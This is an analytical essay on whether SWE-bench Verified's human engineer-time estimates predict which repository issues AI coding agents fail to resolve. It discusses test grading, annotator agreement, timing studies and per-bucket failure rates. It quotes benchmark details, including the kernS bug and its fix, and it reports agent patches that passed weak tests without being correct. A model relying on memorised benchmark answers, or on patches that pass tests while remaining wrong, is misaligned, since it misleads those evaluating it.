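# Does estimated engineer time predict which repository issues language models fail to resolve?

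## What is being predicted, and from what?

SWE-bench is a benchmark that tests whether language models can resolve issues, which are bug reports or requests filed against a code repository, by changing the code. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 2,294 such problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. The best model they tried, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of them.

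Some of the problems were nearly impossible to solve because the issue was too vague or the tests were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 issues that had passed screening by professional software developers. The programmer Simon Willison counted 231 issues from the web framework Django, nearly half the subset, and another 75 from the algebra library SymPy. The screeners also estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer, placing each issue in one of four time ranges, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. Each issue therefore has both a human estimate of effort and a long record of which models failed it, so anyone can compare the two.

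### One issue, from bug report to verdict

OpenAI's own example of a good issue concerns `kernS`, a SymPy function that turns a string of text into an algebraic expression while trying to keep SymPy from rearranging it. SymPy changes `2*(x + y)` to `2*x + 2*y` when it is typed directly, but `kernS` keeps the brackets. An agent's only description of the problem is the issue's title ("kernS: 'kern' referenced before assignment"), a few lines of code that pass `(2*x)/(x-1)` to the function, and the resulting error.

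The model also gets the repository as it was just before the human developers fixed the bug. In the older SymPy source, the bug is in `kernS`, which adds a space wherever a bracket directly follows a multiplication or minus sign. If the string now contains a space, the function creates a placeholder name, stores it in the variable `kern`, and replaces the spaces with it. The next line checks whether the placeholder occurs in the string. But in `(2*x)/(x-1)` no bracket follows a multiplication or minus sign, so `kern` is never given a value, and Python stops with an error when the check reads it.

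An agent is a language model together with its scaffold, meaning the tools, prompts and control loop through which it works on the repository. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a loop in which the model reasons, issues a command, sees the output and repeats, with tools for running shell commands and editing files. Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes the repository history after the issue, because it contains the human fix. In a transcript from *SWE-agent* (2024), a paper on an early scaffold, the agent works on another SymPy issue. It writes a script that reproduces the bug, runs it, confirms the wrong value, then searches for a file named `derivative.py` and finds none.

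A very small patch is enough to fix `kernS`. Current SymPy code runs the check only when a placeholder exists, and an added `else` branch covers the other case. An agent could fix the bug just by indenting the one faulty line, because the function already sets the relevant flag to false in its opening lines. An agent could also plausibly make the mistake of initializing `kern` to `None`, which would only replace one error with another, because Python cannot search for `None` inside a string.

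Grading depends on how the code behaves, not on whether the agent's patch matches the reference patch, which is the change that the human developers merged. Jimenez and colleagues' grading program restores the original repository, adds the developers' updated test files, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. The agent has seen none of these tests. Some of them failed before the human fix and must now pass; for `kernS` this is a new line asserting that the function turns `(2*x)/(x-1)` into the right expression. Others passed before and must still pass, to guard against repairs that break something else. The median problem in the original SWE-bench has one test of the first kind and 51 of the second. If any test fails, the issue counts as unresolved. The patch that indents one line would pass, and the `None` patch would fail. An agent's resolve rate is the share of issues on which its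 patch passes all the hidden tests.

That rate depends on both the model and the scaffold around it, which together make up the agent. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier selection, with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. The SWE-bench website therefore has a "Bash Only" comparison for language models, separate from its main leaderboard of whole systems.

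The verdict is also an imperfect measure of correctness. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 issues that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. Reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. For one issue, from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so a sound patch that gives the function any other name fails.

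The tests also accept some incorrect patches, so predicting "failure" on this benchmark means predicting the result of a particular set of tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examines an issue in which SymPy wrongly reported an error about imaginary coordinates. One agent's patch removed the error and passed the tests, but it also removed the error in a case where the coordinate really was complex. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which strengthened the tests, describes an agent that repaired the main constructor of SymPy's permutation class but not the helper methods that also build permutations.

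### What the developers estimated

The wording of the time question defines the predictor. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* has the developers estimate how long an experienced software engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the codebase would need to understand the problem, find a solution and write the code. A trivial change, such as adding some assertions to a function, falls under 15 minutes, and a small change that takes a bit of thought falls between 15 minutes and 1 hour. Rewriting much of a function or editing several files suggests 1 to 4 hours, and an esoteric problem that requires research and more than 100 changed lines suggests over 4 hours. By these descriptions, the `kernS` fix, which moves one line and adds two, looks like it would take under 15 minutes.

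Most issues in the benchmark are estimated to take an engineer less than an hour. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report estimates of under 15 minutes for 39% of the issues, 15 minutes to an hour for 52%, and 1 to 4 hours for 8%. Only three issues have estimates above 4 hours.

The times are estimates by developers who had the reference patch in front of them and did not write the fix themselves. Two assumptions behind the estimates also make them a weaker guide to whether a model will fail. First, where an issue was too ambiguous to solve, the developers could assume that someone had clarified the requirements, but the agent gets no such clarification. Second, OpenAI says that the times assume an engineer who can work out the solution, and that it would expect typical engineers to solve fewer than 100% of the issues. A bug that half of all engineers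 would never track down and the other half would fix in ten minutes would therefore go in the shortest bucket, even though it is hard.

The question is how well an issue's time bucket alone predicts whether an agent's patch will pass the hidden tests.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Engineer time predicts failure" could mean that agents fail a larger share of slow issues than of quick ones. It could also mean something more demanding about ranking, that of two individual issues, agents usually fail the one with the longer estimate. Or it could be a causal claim that agents fail slow issues because of whatever makes them slow. Evidence for the first claim, which is about averages, is often mistaken for evidence of the other two.

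A small invented example keeps them apart. Ten agents attempt ten issues, and agent X is one of the ten.

| Issue | Estimated time | Agents that fail, of 10 | Agent X | Files changed in reference patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | under 15 min | 0 | resolves | 1 |
| B | under 15 min | 1 | resolves | 1 |
| C | under 15 min | 3 | resolves | 1 |
| D | under 15 min | 8 | fails | 3 |
| E | 15 min to 1 h | 2 | resolves | 1 |
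| F | 15 min to 1 h | 4 | resolves | 1 |
| G | 15 min to 1 h | 5 | fails | 2 |
| H | 15 min to 1 h | 7 | fails | 2 |
| I | 1 to 4 h | 6 | fails | 2 |
| J | 1 to 4 h | 9 | fails | 4 |

The claim about averages can be tested by comparing the failure rates in each bucket. Agent X fails one of the four quickest issues, two of the next four and both of the slowest, giving rates of 25%, 50% and 100%. Across all ten agents, the rates are 30%, 45% and 75%, so the claim holds in this example. Vals AI, a company that tests models, publishes the same kind of breakdown for 88 real models, all using the same minimal scaffold. These rates can be unreliable when a bucket is small. Only three issues are rated above 4 hours, so one lucky patch lowers that bucket's failure rate by 33 percentage points.

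The claim about ranking needs a different measure, such as Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated, and -1 when one is the reverse of the other. Each issue gets one position by estimated time and another by the number of agents that fail it, and the rank correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of positions. Issues in the same bucket share the average of their positions, so A to D are all at 2.5, E to H at 6.5, and I and J at 9.5. For the ten issues, the rank correlation is 0.55. Much of the gap between this and 1 comes from issue D, a quick fix that eight agents fail. Without D, the correlation would be 0.82.

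The buckets also limit the rank correlation, because they don't order the issues inside them. The ten issues could reach only 0.93 even if none were out of place. In SWE-bench Verified, where two buckets hold 91% of the issues, the limit is about 0.89, assuming that no two issues tie on how many agents fail them.

Rank correlation needs a graded measure of difficulty, such as the number of agents that fail. A single agent either resolves an issue or does not, so the usual measure is AUC ("area under the curve"). If one issue that the agent failed and one that it resolved are picked at random, the AUC is the chance that the predictor gave the failure the higher risk score, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Here the risk score is the time bucket. Agent X has five failures and five successes, which makes 25 pairs. The failure has the longer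 estimate in 16 pairs and the shorter one in 2, and the other 7 are ties, so the AUC is (16 + 3.5) / 25, or 0.78. Agent X's failure rate quadruples from the quickest bucket to the slowest, but someone who used the buckets to pick the failure in each pair, tossing a coin for ties, would still be wrong more than one time in five.

Stanford AIMS's *SWE-bench Verified* reports an AUC of 0.941 for predictions of 134 real agents' results on the 500 issues, made by a statistical model (item response theory) fitted to the agents' other results. Comparing time ratings with this figure is not quite fair to them, because part of the 0.941 comes from knowing which agents are strong, and a time rating contains no information about the agent.

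No such number can establish the causal claim. In the last column of the table, agent X resolves every issue whose reference patch changes one file and fails every issue whose patch changes more, whatever the time bucket. The time estimate adds nothing once the number of files is known, but it still has an AUC of 0.78 because slower fixes tend to change more files. Real ratings also rise with patch size. Brand and Denain found that reference patches change 5 lines on average in the quickest bucket, 14 in the next and 50 in the range from 1 to 4 hours. The number of files might itself only be correlated with the real cause. To find out why an agent failed, one has to read the failed patch, or change one feature of the issue and run the agent again. In the Pylint case, the cause was a function name in a test, which has nothing to do with how long the fix takes.

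### Who would use such a predictor

The most practical use is delegation. Before running an agent, a team can estimate how long each open issue would take an engineer, and many teams already do. If the estimates rank issues well, the team can give the safe ones to an agent and keep the rest for its engineers. Failure rates per bucket would help less, because the team would know to expect more trouble among the slow issues but not which quick issue will turn out like D.

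People who build benchmarks can work with averages, because they want a set that is hard enough overall. They would like to know whether it is before paying for thousands of runs. When OpenAI chose its 500 issues, it kept as many of those rated above an hour as it could and chose the rest at random. It also noted that others could use the ratings to report results separately for an easy group of 196 issues and a hard group of 45.

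People also want to state progress in human units. "80% on SWE-bench Verified" means little to an outsider, but an employer or a regulator can picture a model that "fixes bugs that take an engineer up to an hour". Brand and Denain come close to this when they write that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python repositories on their own. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, goes further and expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of human task at which the model should succeed half the time. This measure requires failure to rise fairly regularly with task length. Applying it to work other than Python bug fixes also requires assuming that length itself makes tasks hard for models, or that whatever makes them hard is correlated with length in that work too.

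## How were the time ratings made, and how accurate are they?

The time ratings are a by-product of OpenAI's check on which SWE-bench issues were fair tests of a model. OpenAI had 93 developers with Python experience examine 1,699 issues, sampled at random from the full set. The developers first had to pass an onboarding test based on 50 issues that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. They did not need to know the codebases beforehand, but they had time to get familiar with each one. Three developers independently labelled each issue.

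Annotators answered the time question near the end of OpenAI's questionnaire, after judging whether the issue was clear, studying the reference patch and the tests, and judging whether the tests were fair. They chose a time bucket and explained the choice in writing. They later rated their confidence in all their answers together, so the time rating has no separate confidence score.

Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) estimated in *SPICE*, a paper on automating this kind of labelling, that the whole campaign took about 2,265 hours. That averages about 27 minutes per annotator per issue for all the questions, which leaves little time to attempt a fix.

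### From three opinions to one label

*SWE-smith* (2025), a paper on generating practice tasks for coding agents, gives the rule that turned three time ratings into one label. The label is the bucket that most annotators chose, or the median if all three chose differently. Either way it is the middle rating, so one annotator who disagreed with the other two could not change it. For example, an issue that two annotators rated "under 15 minutes" and the third rated "1 to 4 hours" has the label "under 15 minutes", the same as if all three had agreed. For the quality questions, OpenAI instead took the most severe of the three answers, so a single annotator could remove an issue from the benchmark.

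The published figures on annotator agreement cover only the quality questions, not the time ratings. Oliva and colleagues, who calculated them from the released annotations, left out the time ratings because OpenAI had not used those to decide which issues were sound. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.41 for the fairness of the tests and between 0.21 and 0.24 for the clarity of the issue, all below the usual minimum of about 0.67 for trusting such labels.

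The same researchers then applied OpenAI's two quality questions to 840 issues from another dataset. Their agreement never reached 0.67 in seven weeks of labelling, despite regular meetings to settle disputes. They agreed most about the tests in a week when many issues came from a project they had already discussed at length, and least when they reached a project that none of them knew well. If the same is true of time ratings, they will be noisier for less familiar repositories.

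Time may be easier to agree on than quality, though. For *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), a related benchmark whose issues include images, three annotators sorted 100 issues into the same four time buckets. Their Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.78. But the same three people rated all 100 issues, whereas OpenAI spread its issues over 93 people, who may have had different ideas of what an experienced engineer can do in an hour. High agreement also doesn't make the ratings accurate, since three people who all judge by patch length will agree closely even if length is a poor guide to time.

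### Why slow issues are rare in the benchmark

The released dataset has 194 issues rated under 15 minutes, 261 from 15 minutes to 1 hour, 42 from 1 to 4 hours and 3 above 4 hours. OpenAI's hard group of 45 issues combines the two longest categories, but its easy group of 196 has two more issues than the shortest category.

Issues estimated to take more than an hour were much more common before the screening. OpenAI reports that 77.8% of the 1,699 original issues had estimates under an hour, so about 377 (22.2%) were above it. A single annotator's serious objection was enough to exclude an issue, and the screening removed 68.3% of the sample, leaving about 539 issues. OpenAI kept as many of the longer ones as it could, so the 45 in the benchmark should be nearly all the longer issues that passed. This implies that the screening passed about 37% of the issues under an hour but only about 12%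 of those above it.

The most likely explanation is that a larger change gives the tests more chances to depend on something the issue never mentions, such as the name of a new function. Whatever the reason, the slow issues selected for SWE-bench Verified are less likely to be vague than slow issues in an ordinary repository, so the benchmark may understate how much worse agents do on slow work.

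The remaining issues also need small fixes by the standards of newer benchmarks. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether models can prove their fixes correct, reports that fixes in SWE-bench Verified change a mean of 14.3 lines in 1.25 files. For the 266 issues it took from SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark, the means are 145.5 lines and 3.4 files. The issue descriptions are about equally long in both, with medians of 1,185 and 1,226 characters, so the length of a description is a poor guide to the size of the fix. Brand and Denain also cite an analysis by Amazon that classes 87% of SWE-bench Verified issues as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as restructuring of existing code.

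### How noise and a narrow range weaken a correlation

Suppose that the time an engineer really needs is a good predictor of failure. The ratings could still look like a poor one, because errors in a measurement weaken its correlation with everything else. The psychologist Charles Spearman, who also devised the rank correlation, worked out by how much:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the time ratings × reliability of the difficulty measure)

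Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from real differences between issues rather than error, so a measurement without error has a reliability of 1. Model difficulty is fairly reliable when many agents have attempted every issue, so 0.95 is a reasonable guess. The reliability of the time ratings is unknown, but the agreement figures above suggest a range.

Combining three ratings cancels some of the error. If one annotator's rating has reliability r, the average of three has reliability 3r / (1 + 2r), and the middle rating should have a similar reliability. If single annotators were as unreliable about time as OpenAI's were about the tests, and the alpha of 0.41 is treated as a rough reliability, the combined rating would have a reliability of 0.68. Using the 0.78 from SWE-bench Multimodal instead would give 0.91.

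If, for example, the true correlation between time needed and model difficulty were 0.60, the observed correlation would be 0.60 × √(0.68 × 0.95), or 0.48, with the lower reliability and 0.56 with the higher one. Noise of this size would weaken a real relationship but would not hide it.

A narrow range of times does further damage. Height predicts success at basketball in the general population, but much less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall. If selecting issues by time shrinks the spread of their times to a fraction u of what it was, a correlation r becomes

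r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

as long as the underlying relationship is a straight line with even scatter. (The times should be on a logarithmic scale here, so that going from 10 minutes to 20 counts as much as going from 1 hour to 2.) Suppose the times in the benchmark have 70% of the spread found among all the issues a team handles. The true correlation of 0.60 would then fall to 0.46 before any rating error, and to 0.37 with the lower reliability.

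The four coarse buckets also lose information, which caps the rank correlation at about 0.89. That alone would lower a correlation of 0.60 to roughly 0.53. Multiplying this loss by the others would count part of it twice, because the buckets themselves cause some of the annotators' disagreement. For example, two people who estimate 14 and 16 minutes put the issue in different buckets.

Whether to correct for these losses depends on the question. Someone asking whether long tasks are inherently hard for models should correct upwards. A team that has only estimates should not correct for rating error, because it will make the same kind of error when it chooses which issues to delegate.

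Spearman's formula also assumes the errors are random. If annotators systematically underrated bugs that are hard to find but easy to fix, and agents failed to fix those bugs especially often, the ratings would predict failure less well than the formula implies. The ratings could even predict failure better than real working time does if a feature that makes agents fail also influenced the annotators.

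### The ratings against the clock

The direct way to check an estimate is to time someone doing the work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's main paper on time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) report seven timed attempts by contractors on six issues from SWE-bench Verified. To compare these times with the ratings, the researchers represented each bucket by the geometric mean of its two ends. This average suits times because it treats twice as long and half as long as equally large differences.

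| Time bucket | Issues in the benchmark | Single-number estimate | Measured times | Geometric mean of measured times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 15 min | 194 | 3.9 min | 8, 26, 67 and 84 min | 32.9 min |
| 15 min to 1 h | 261 | 30 min | none | none |
| 1 to 4 h | 42 | 120 min | between 2 and 3 h on both issues | 131.6 min |
| over 4 h | 3 | 480 min | none | none |

Three of the four issues labeled as taking under 15 minutes took longer, and two of them took more than an hour. The sample is small, but METR picked it at random. If only one in five issues in this bucket took such contractors longer than 15 minutes, the chance of finding three or more among four would be below 3%. So the label is probably wrong for a large share of the bucket, at least when someone new to the codebase does the work.

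The two slow issues fell within their estimated range. As a result, the single-number estimates for the shortest bucket and the 1-to-4-hour bucket differ by a factor of 31, but the measured averages differ by a factor of only 4. If an issue's difficulty for an agent depends on the time an outsider needs, failure rates should differ less between these buckets than their labels suggest.

Part of the explanation may be that every newcomer needs a fixed amount of time to get started, whatever the task. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts at other tasks and found that on those lasting 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. A newcomer to a repository must also find the relevant code. Adding half an hour to both estimates would turn 4 minutes into 34 and 2 hours into 2.5 hours, which is close to what METR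 measured. OpenAI's question excludes much of this time, since it is about an engineer who has already spent a few hours in the codebase.

The ratings did get the order right. Both slow issues took longer than all four quick ones, which would happen by chance one time in 15. Brand and Denain think METR's timings suggest that the estimates are too optimistic, but they add that six issues are too few for strong conclusions and that METR doesn't specify how well the contractors knew the repositories. The largest gap in this evidence is that METR timed no issue from the middle bucket, which holds more than half of the benchmark.

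### Maintainers and contractors

How long an issue takes depends on who does it. To measure how much, Kwa and colleagues collected five recent issues from an internal METR repository, which no model could have seen in training, and split one of them in two. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took and had outside contractors attempt the same work. Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) also attempted each issue, usually five or more times. Maintainers graded the results as they would a colleague's code: 1 for a change they could merge as it stood, 0.75 for one with only trivial flaws, 0.25 for one that needed minor corrections first, and 0 for one that needed a fundamental rewrite.

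Four of the six tasks have times for both groups. The last column below is the unweighted average of the three models' mean scores.

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | Models' average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-2, half of the split issue | 5 min | 69 min (on a slight variant) | 1 | 0.62 |
| 1, a pipeline step that crashed on a missing path | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 0.56 |
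| 11, short comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| 8, a change to a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as maintainers. Judged by maintainer time, the models did surprisingly badly. Issue 11 took a maintainer 5 minutes, but the models failed to fix it in about 30 attempts. METR found that the results were roughly what contractor times would predict, given the same models' performance on its other tasks. The models' average score also falls with each increase in contractor time, whereas maintainer time does not distinguish the first three tasks.

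Four tasks are too few to establish whether contractor time predicts the agents' failures. The contractor who spent 113 minutes on issue 8 produced a change that was not ready to merge, so a finished fix would have taken longer. The contractors' times also differ by less than a factor of two, which seems too little to explain a fall in the agents' results from 0.62 to zero. METR's staff noticed that contractors and agents struggled for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools, and one had to ask what the data-management program DVC was. The agents knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of a working codebase. Contractor time may therefore match the agents' results without measuring what made the agents fail.

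OpenAI's imagined engineer has a few hours of familiarity with the repository, which falls between METR's two groups. It is unclear which group is the better comparison for an agent working on SWE-bench Verified. Like a contractor, an agent starts every issue without having worked in the repository before. But Django and SymPy are public and popular, and Brand and Denain argue that models were probably trained on their architecture, style and even particular issues. An agent may therefore have some of a maintainer's advantages on these repositories, which it would lack in a company's private repository.

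### Do the ratings measure time or patch size?

The ratings rise with patch size, as Brand and Denain's line counts showed. Bigger fixes may really take longer, and the annotators may have recognised this. Or the annotators, who had no time to attempt the work, may have based their estimates on the patch they could see.

The procedure encouraged annotators to judge time by the size of the patch, because they had just studied it and OpenAI's examples for the two longest buckets refer to the size of the change. The annotators of *SWE-bench Multimodal* also named patch size among their strongest signals, along with the kinds of code entities the fix involved.

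Time estimates made by models also seem to depend partly on the size of the change. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), GPT-5 read summaries of coding sessions and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. For one staff member, the number of lines committed in a day explained about 46% of the variation in that day's estimated minutes (a correlation of 0.68).

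The reference patch shows the code someone had to write but not the search that came before it. A bug that takes two hours to trace may have a one-line patch. An annotator who has read that line already knows where the bug is and may underestimate how long it would take to find. This could be one reason some of METR's "quick" issues took over an hour, although the paper doesn't separate the time spent searching from the time spent writing in those attempts.

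If the ratings partly reflect patch size, a count of changed lines might predict failure just as well. A team choosing which open issues to delegate has no reference patch, so its estimates lack information that OpenAI's annotators had.

### How well engineers forecast their own work

Estimates made before the work starts are closer to what such a team would use. The best evidence on them comes from a METR trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI tools, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use the tools on that task.

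The correlation between forecast and reported time was 0.59 for issues on which developers could not use AI and 0.64 for issues on which they could. Without AI, the forecasts therefore accounted for about 35% of the variation in working time (0.59 squared). One developer expected to spend an hour fixing a language-processing function that treated every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence, but finished in 24 minutes without AI.

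The developers made these forecasts under favourable conditions, because they knew the code and were predicting their own speed. They also reported their own times and may have rounded them towards their forecasts, which would raise the correlation. But METR asked for issues of at most two hours, and such a narrow range lowers the correlation. The developers were better at judging which issues would take longer than at judging how AI would affect their overall speed. They expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, but it lengthened the work by 19%.

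Ticket records from a larger set of projects show similar results. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) uses 1,000 software tasks from JIRA, a work-tracking system, each with a developer's initial estimate and a tracked completion time. The rank correlation between estimated and tracked times was 0.50, and the ordinary correlation between their logarithms was 0.67. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which saw only each ticket's title and description, the figures were 0.44 and 0.46. It ranked tasks nearly as well as the developers did but was worse at judging how much their lengths differed, because it overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones.

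Time estimates can agree with each other more closely than with the time tasks actually take. In METR's transcript study, GPT-5's estimates had a logarithmic correlation of 0.83 with 34 estimates by staff members, and on average came within a factor of two or three of them. METR compares this correlation with the 0.67 from the JIRA tickets, but the JIRA figure is a correlation between estimates and tracked times. Nobody timed the 34 tasks without AI, so both the model and the staff could be wrong in the same direction.

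The JIRA figure gives a rough idea of how well planning estimates can predict failure. Suppose measured time correlated at 0.60 with failure, and a team's forecasts correlated at 0.50 with measured time. If the forecasting errors were unrelated to what makes agents fail, the forecasts would correlate with failure at only 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30. The correlation would be higher only if the engineers' errors happened to match the agents' weaknesses, for instance if an engineer overestimated the time for unfamiliar parts of the code and agents also did badly there.

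## How often do models fail in each time bucket?

Most models fail a larger share of issues in each longer time bucket, but the strongest models of 2026 fail so few that their failure rates barely rise with estimated time. The fullest evidence is Vals AI's comparison of 88 runs on SWE-bench Verified, last updated in September 2026. Vals AI no longer adds new models to it because scores have saturated. All but four runs use mini-swe-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. The other four use commercial coding tools such as Claude Code.

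These seven runs all use the minimal scaffold, and the table gives the percentage of issues resolved:

| Model | Developer | All issues | Under 15 min (194) | 15 min to 1 h (261) | 1 to 4 h (42) | Over 4 h (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 54.4 | 73 | 48 | 14 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 76.4 | 88 | 75 | 40 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 88.6 | 93 | 88 | 74 | 67 |
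| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 93.4 | 92 | 95 | 93 | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 96.2 | 97 | 95 | 98 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | DeepSeek | 96.4 | 97 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 97.0 | 98 | 97 | 90 | 100 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro fails to resolve about 27% of the quickest issues and 86% of those estimated to take 1 to 4 hours. In 82 of the 88 runs, the failure rate rises from the first bucket to the second and again from the second to the third. The other six runs all resolve more than 88% of the benchmark.

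Seven runs resolve at least 95% of all issues. Their combined failure rate is about 3% in the shortest bucket and about 5% in each of the next two. Knowing that an issue is in the third bucket rather than the second would therefore do very little to help a team using one of these models predict failure.

Claude Opus 5 is a partial exception. It fails only 4 of the 42 issues estimated at 1 to 4 hours and 3 or 4 of the 194 quickest issues. The gap between these failure rates is about 8 percentage points, compared with 59 for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Claude Opus 5's failure rate is still about five times as high on the slower issues, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's is about three times as high.

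### The same pattern in older and different agents

OpenAI broke results down by estimated time when it released the benchmark in 2024. GPT-4o's best score had risen from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on the screened version, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the new set was simply easier. Resolve rates had also risen within individual time buckets, most clearly in the two shortest, which suggested that the screening had removed impossible issues from every time bucket.

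*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a paper by ByteDance's Seed team that extends this kind of test to other programming languages, also gives exact figures for a later version of GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified. The model ran with a scaffold based on Agentless, which takes it through fixed steps of finding the faulty code and then repairing it. It resolved 55% of the quickest issues, 28% of the next group and 1 of the 45 issues estimated to take more than an hour.

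Agents with more elaborate scaffolds also do worse on slow issues. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) analysed the 30 best public submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, from many different teams. Weighting its published breakdown gives mean resolve rates of 86% for issues estimated to take under 15 minutes, 72% for 15 minutes to an hour, and 38% for over an hour. *EET* (2026), a paper on stopping agents early to save money, also found substantially higher resolve rates on the 194 quickest issues than on the other 306.

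Some of this gap comes from unfair tests. Aggarwal and Hu had two language models look for issues whose tests require details that the issue never mentions, like the function name in the Pylint example. The two models agreed in flagging 13% of the issues estimated at under 15 minutes, 25% of those at 15 minutes to an hour and 58% of those above an hour. The 30 submissions resolved 93%, 85% and 68% of the unflagged issues in these groups. The gap between the quickest issues and those above an hour is 48 points across all issues but 25 points among the unflagged ones.

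That comparison is rough, because only 19 of the issues estimated at over an hour had no flag, and Aggarwal and Hu note that the flags might also reflect other properties of hard issues. Still, time estimates seem to predict failure partly because slower issues have stricter tests. A team whose engineers review patches by reading them might see a smaller gap in failure rates between quick and slow issues than the benchmark shows.

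The scaffold can also change the gap in failure rates between quick and slow issues. In Vals AI's comparison, GPT 5.5 failed 8% of the quickest issues with the minimal scaffold and 14% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. With either scaffold, it failed half of the issues estimated to take 1 to 4 hours. Some of the difference on the quickest issues may be luck, since an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, but a team that changes its scaffold should still measure the rates again.

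### How much can 42 issues show, or three?

The percentages for the two longest buckets are less precise than the others because they rest on far fewer issues. If we treat the 42 issues from 1 to 4 hours as a random sample of similar work, a 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying resolve rates that fit the result reasonably well. The intervals below use Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

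| Model | Resolved, of 42 | Resolve rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 14% | 7 to 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 40% | 27 to 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31 | 74% | 59 to 85% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38 | 90% | 78 to 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 42 | 100% | 92 to 100% |

The large differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.5 is clearly worse than Claude Opus 5 on these issues, and its 40% rate is far below its 88% in the shortest bucket. Differences among the strongest models are less certain. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 resolved all 42 issues, including the four that Claude Opus 5 failed. If the two models were equally good at this kind of work, all four disagreements would favor the same model one time in eight, so the 10-point lead could easily be chance.

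The bucket above 4 hours contains only three issues, too few to support a conclusion about any model. A model that could resolve half of all such issues would score 0% one time in eight and 100% one time in eight. The Wilson interval is 44 to 100% for three successes out of three and 0 to 56% for none, so even the intervals for the best and worst possible results overlap. In Vals AI's comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 resolved none of the three, while Mistral Large 3, which resolves only 41% of the benchmark, resolved one.

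The seven strongest runs each resolved all three issues estimated to take an engineer more than four hours. These 21 successes in 21 attempts are good evidence that current models can resolve these particular issues. They provide very little evidence about other work of that length, because three issues can't represent its variety, however many models are tested.

### Most failures are on issues rated under an hour

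A high failure rate in the slow buckets doesn't mean that most failures happen there. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 118 issues. The published percentages are rounded, but only one set of whole numbers fits both them and the overall score:

| Time bucket | Issues | Resolved | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 15 min | 194 | 170 | 24 | 12% |
| 15 min to 1 h | 261 | 195 | 66 | 25% |
| 1 to 4 h | 42 | 17 | 25 | 60% |
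| over 4 h | 3 | 0 | 3 | 100% |
| All | 500 | 382 | 118 | 24% |

The model was about three times as likely to fail on issues estimated to take an engineer more than an hour as on issues estimated to take less. But 90 of the 118 failures (76%) were on issues under an hour, because those issues make up 91% of the benchmark.

This limits what a team could gain from the ratings. If a team gave Claude Opus 4.5 only the issues rated under an hour and kept the other 45 for its engineers, the failure rate on the delegated work would fall only from 24% to 20%, and the engineers would have to do 17 issues that the model could have resolved. If the team delegated only the quickest bucket, the failure rate would be 12%. Compared with delegating every issue, it would avoid 94 failures but lose 212 successful fixes.

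Vals AI writes that models differ most clearly on issues from 15 minutes to an hour. This seems to conflict with the percentages, since between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 5 the resolve rate rose by 49 points in that bucket and by 76 points in the next one. But the 15-minute-to-an-hour bucket is so large that it supplied about 130 of the 213 additional issues that Claude Opus 5 resolved, so it has the largest effect on a model's overall score.

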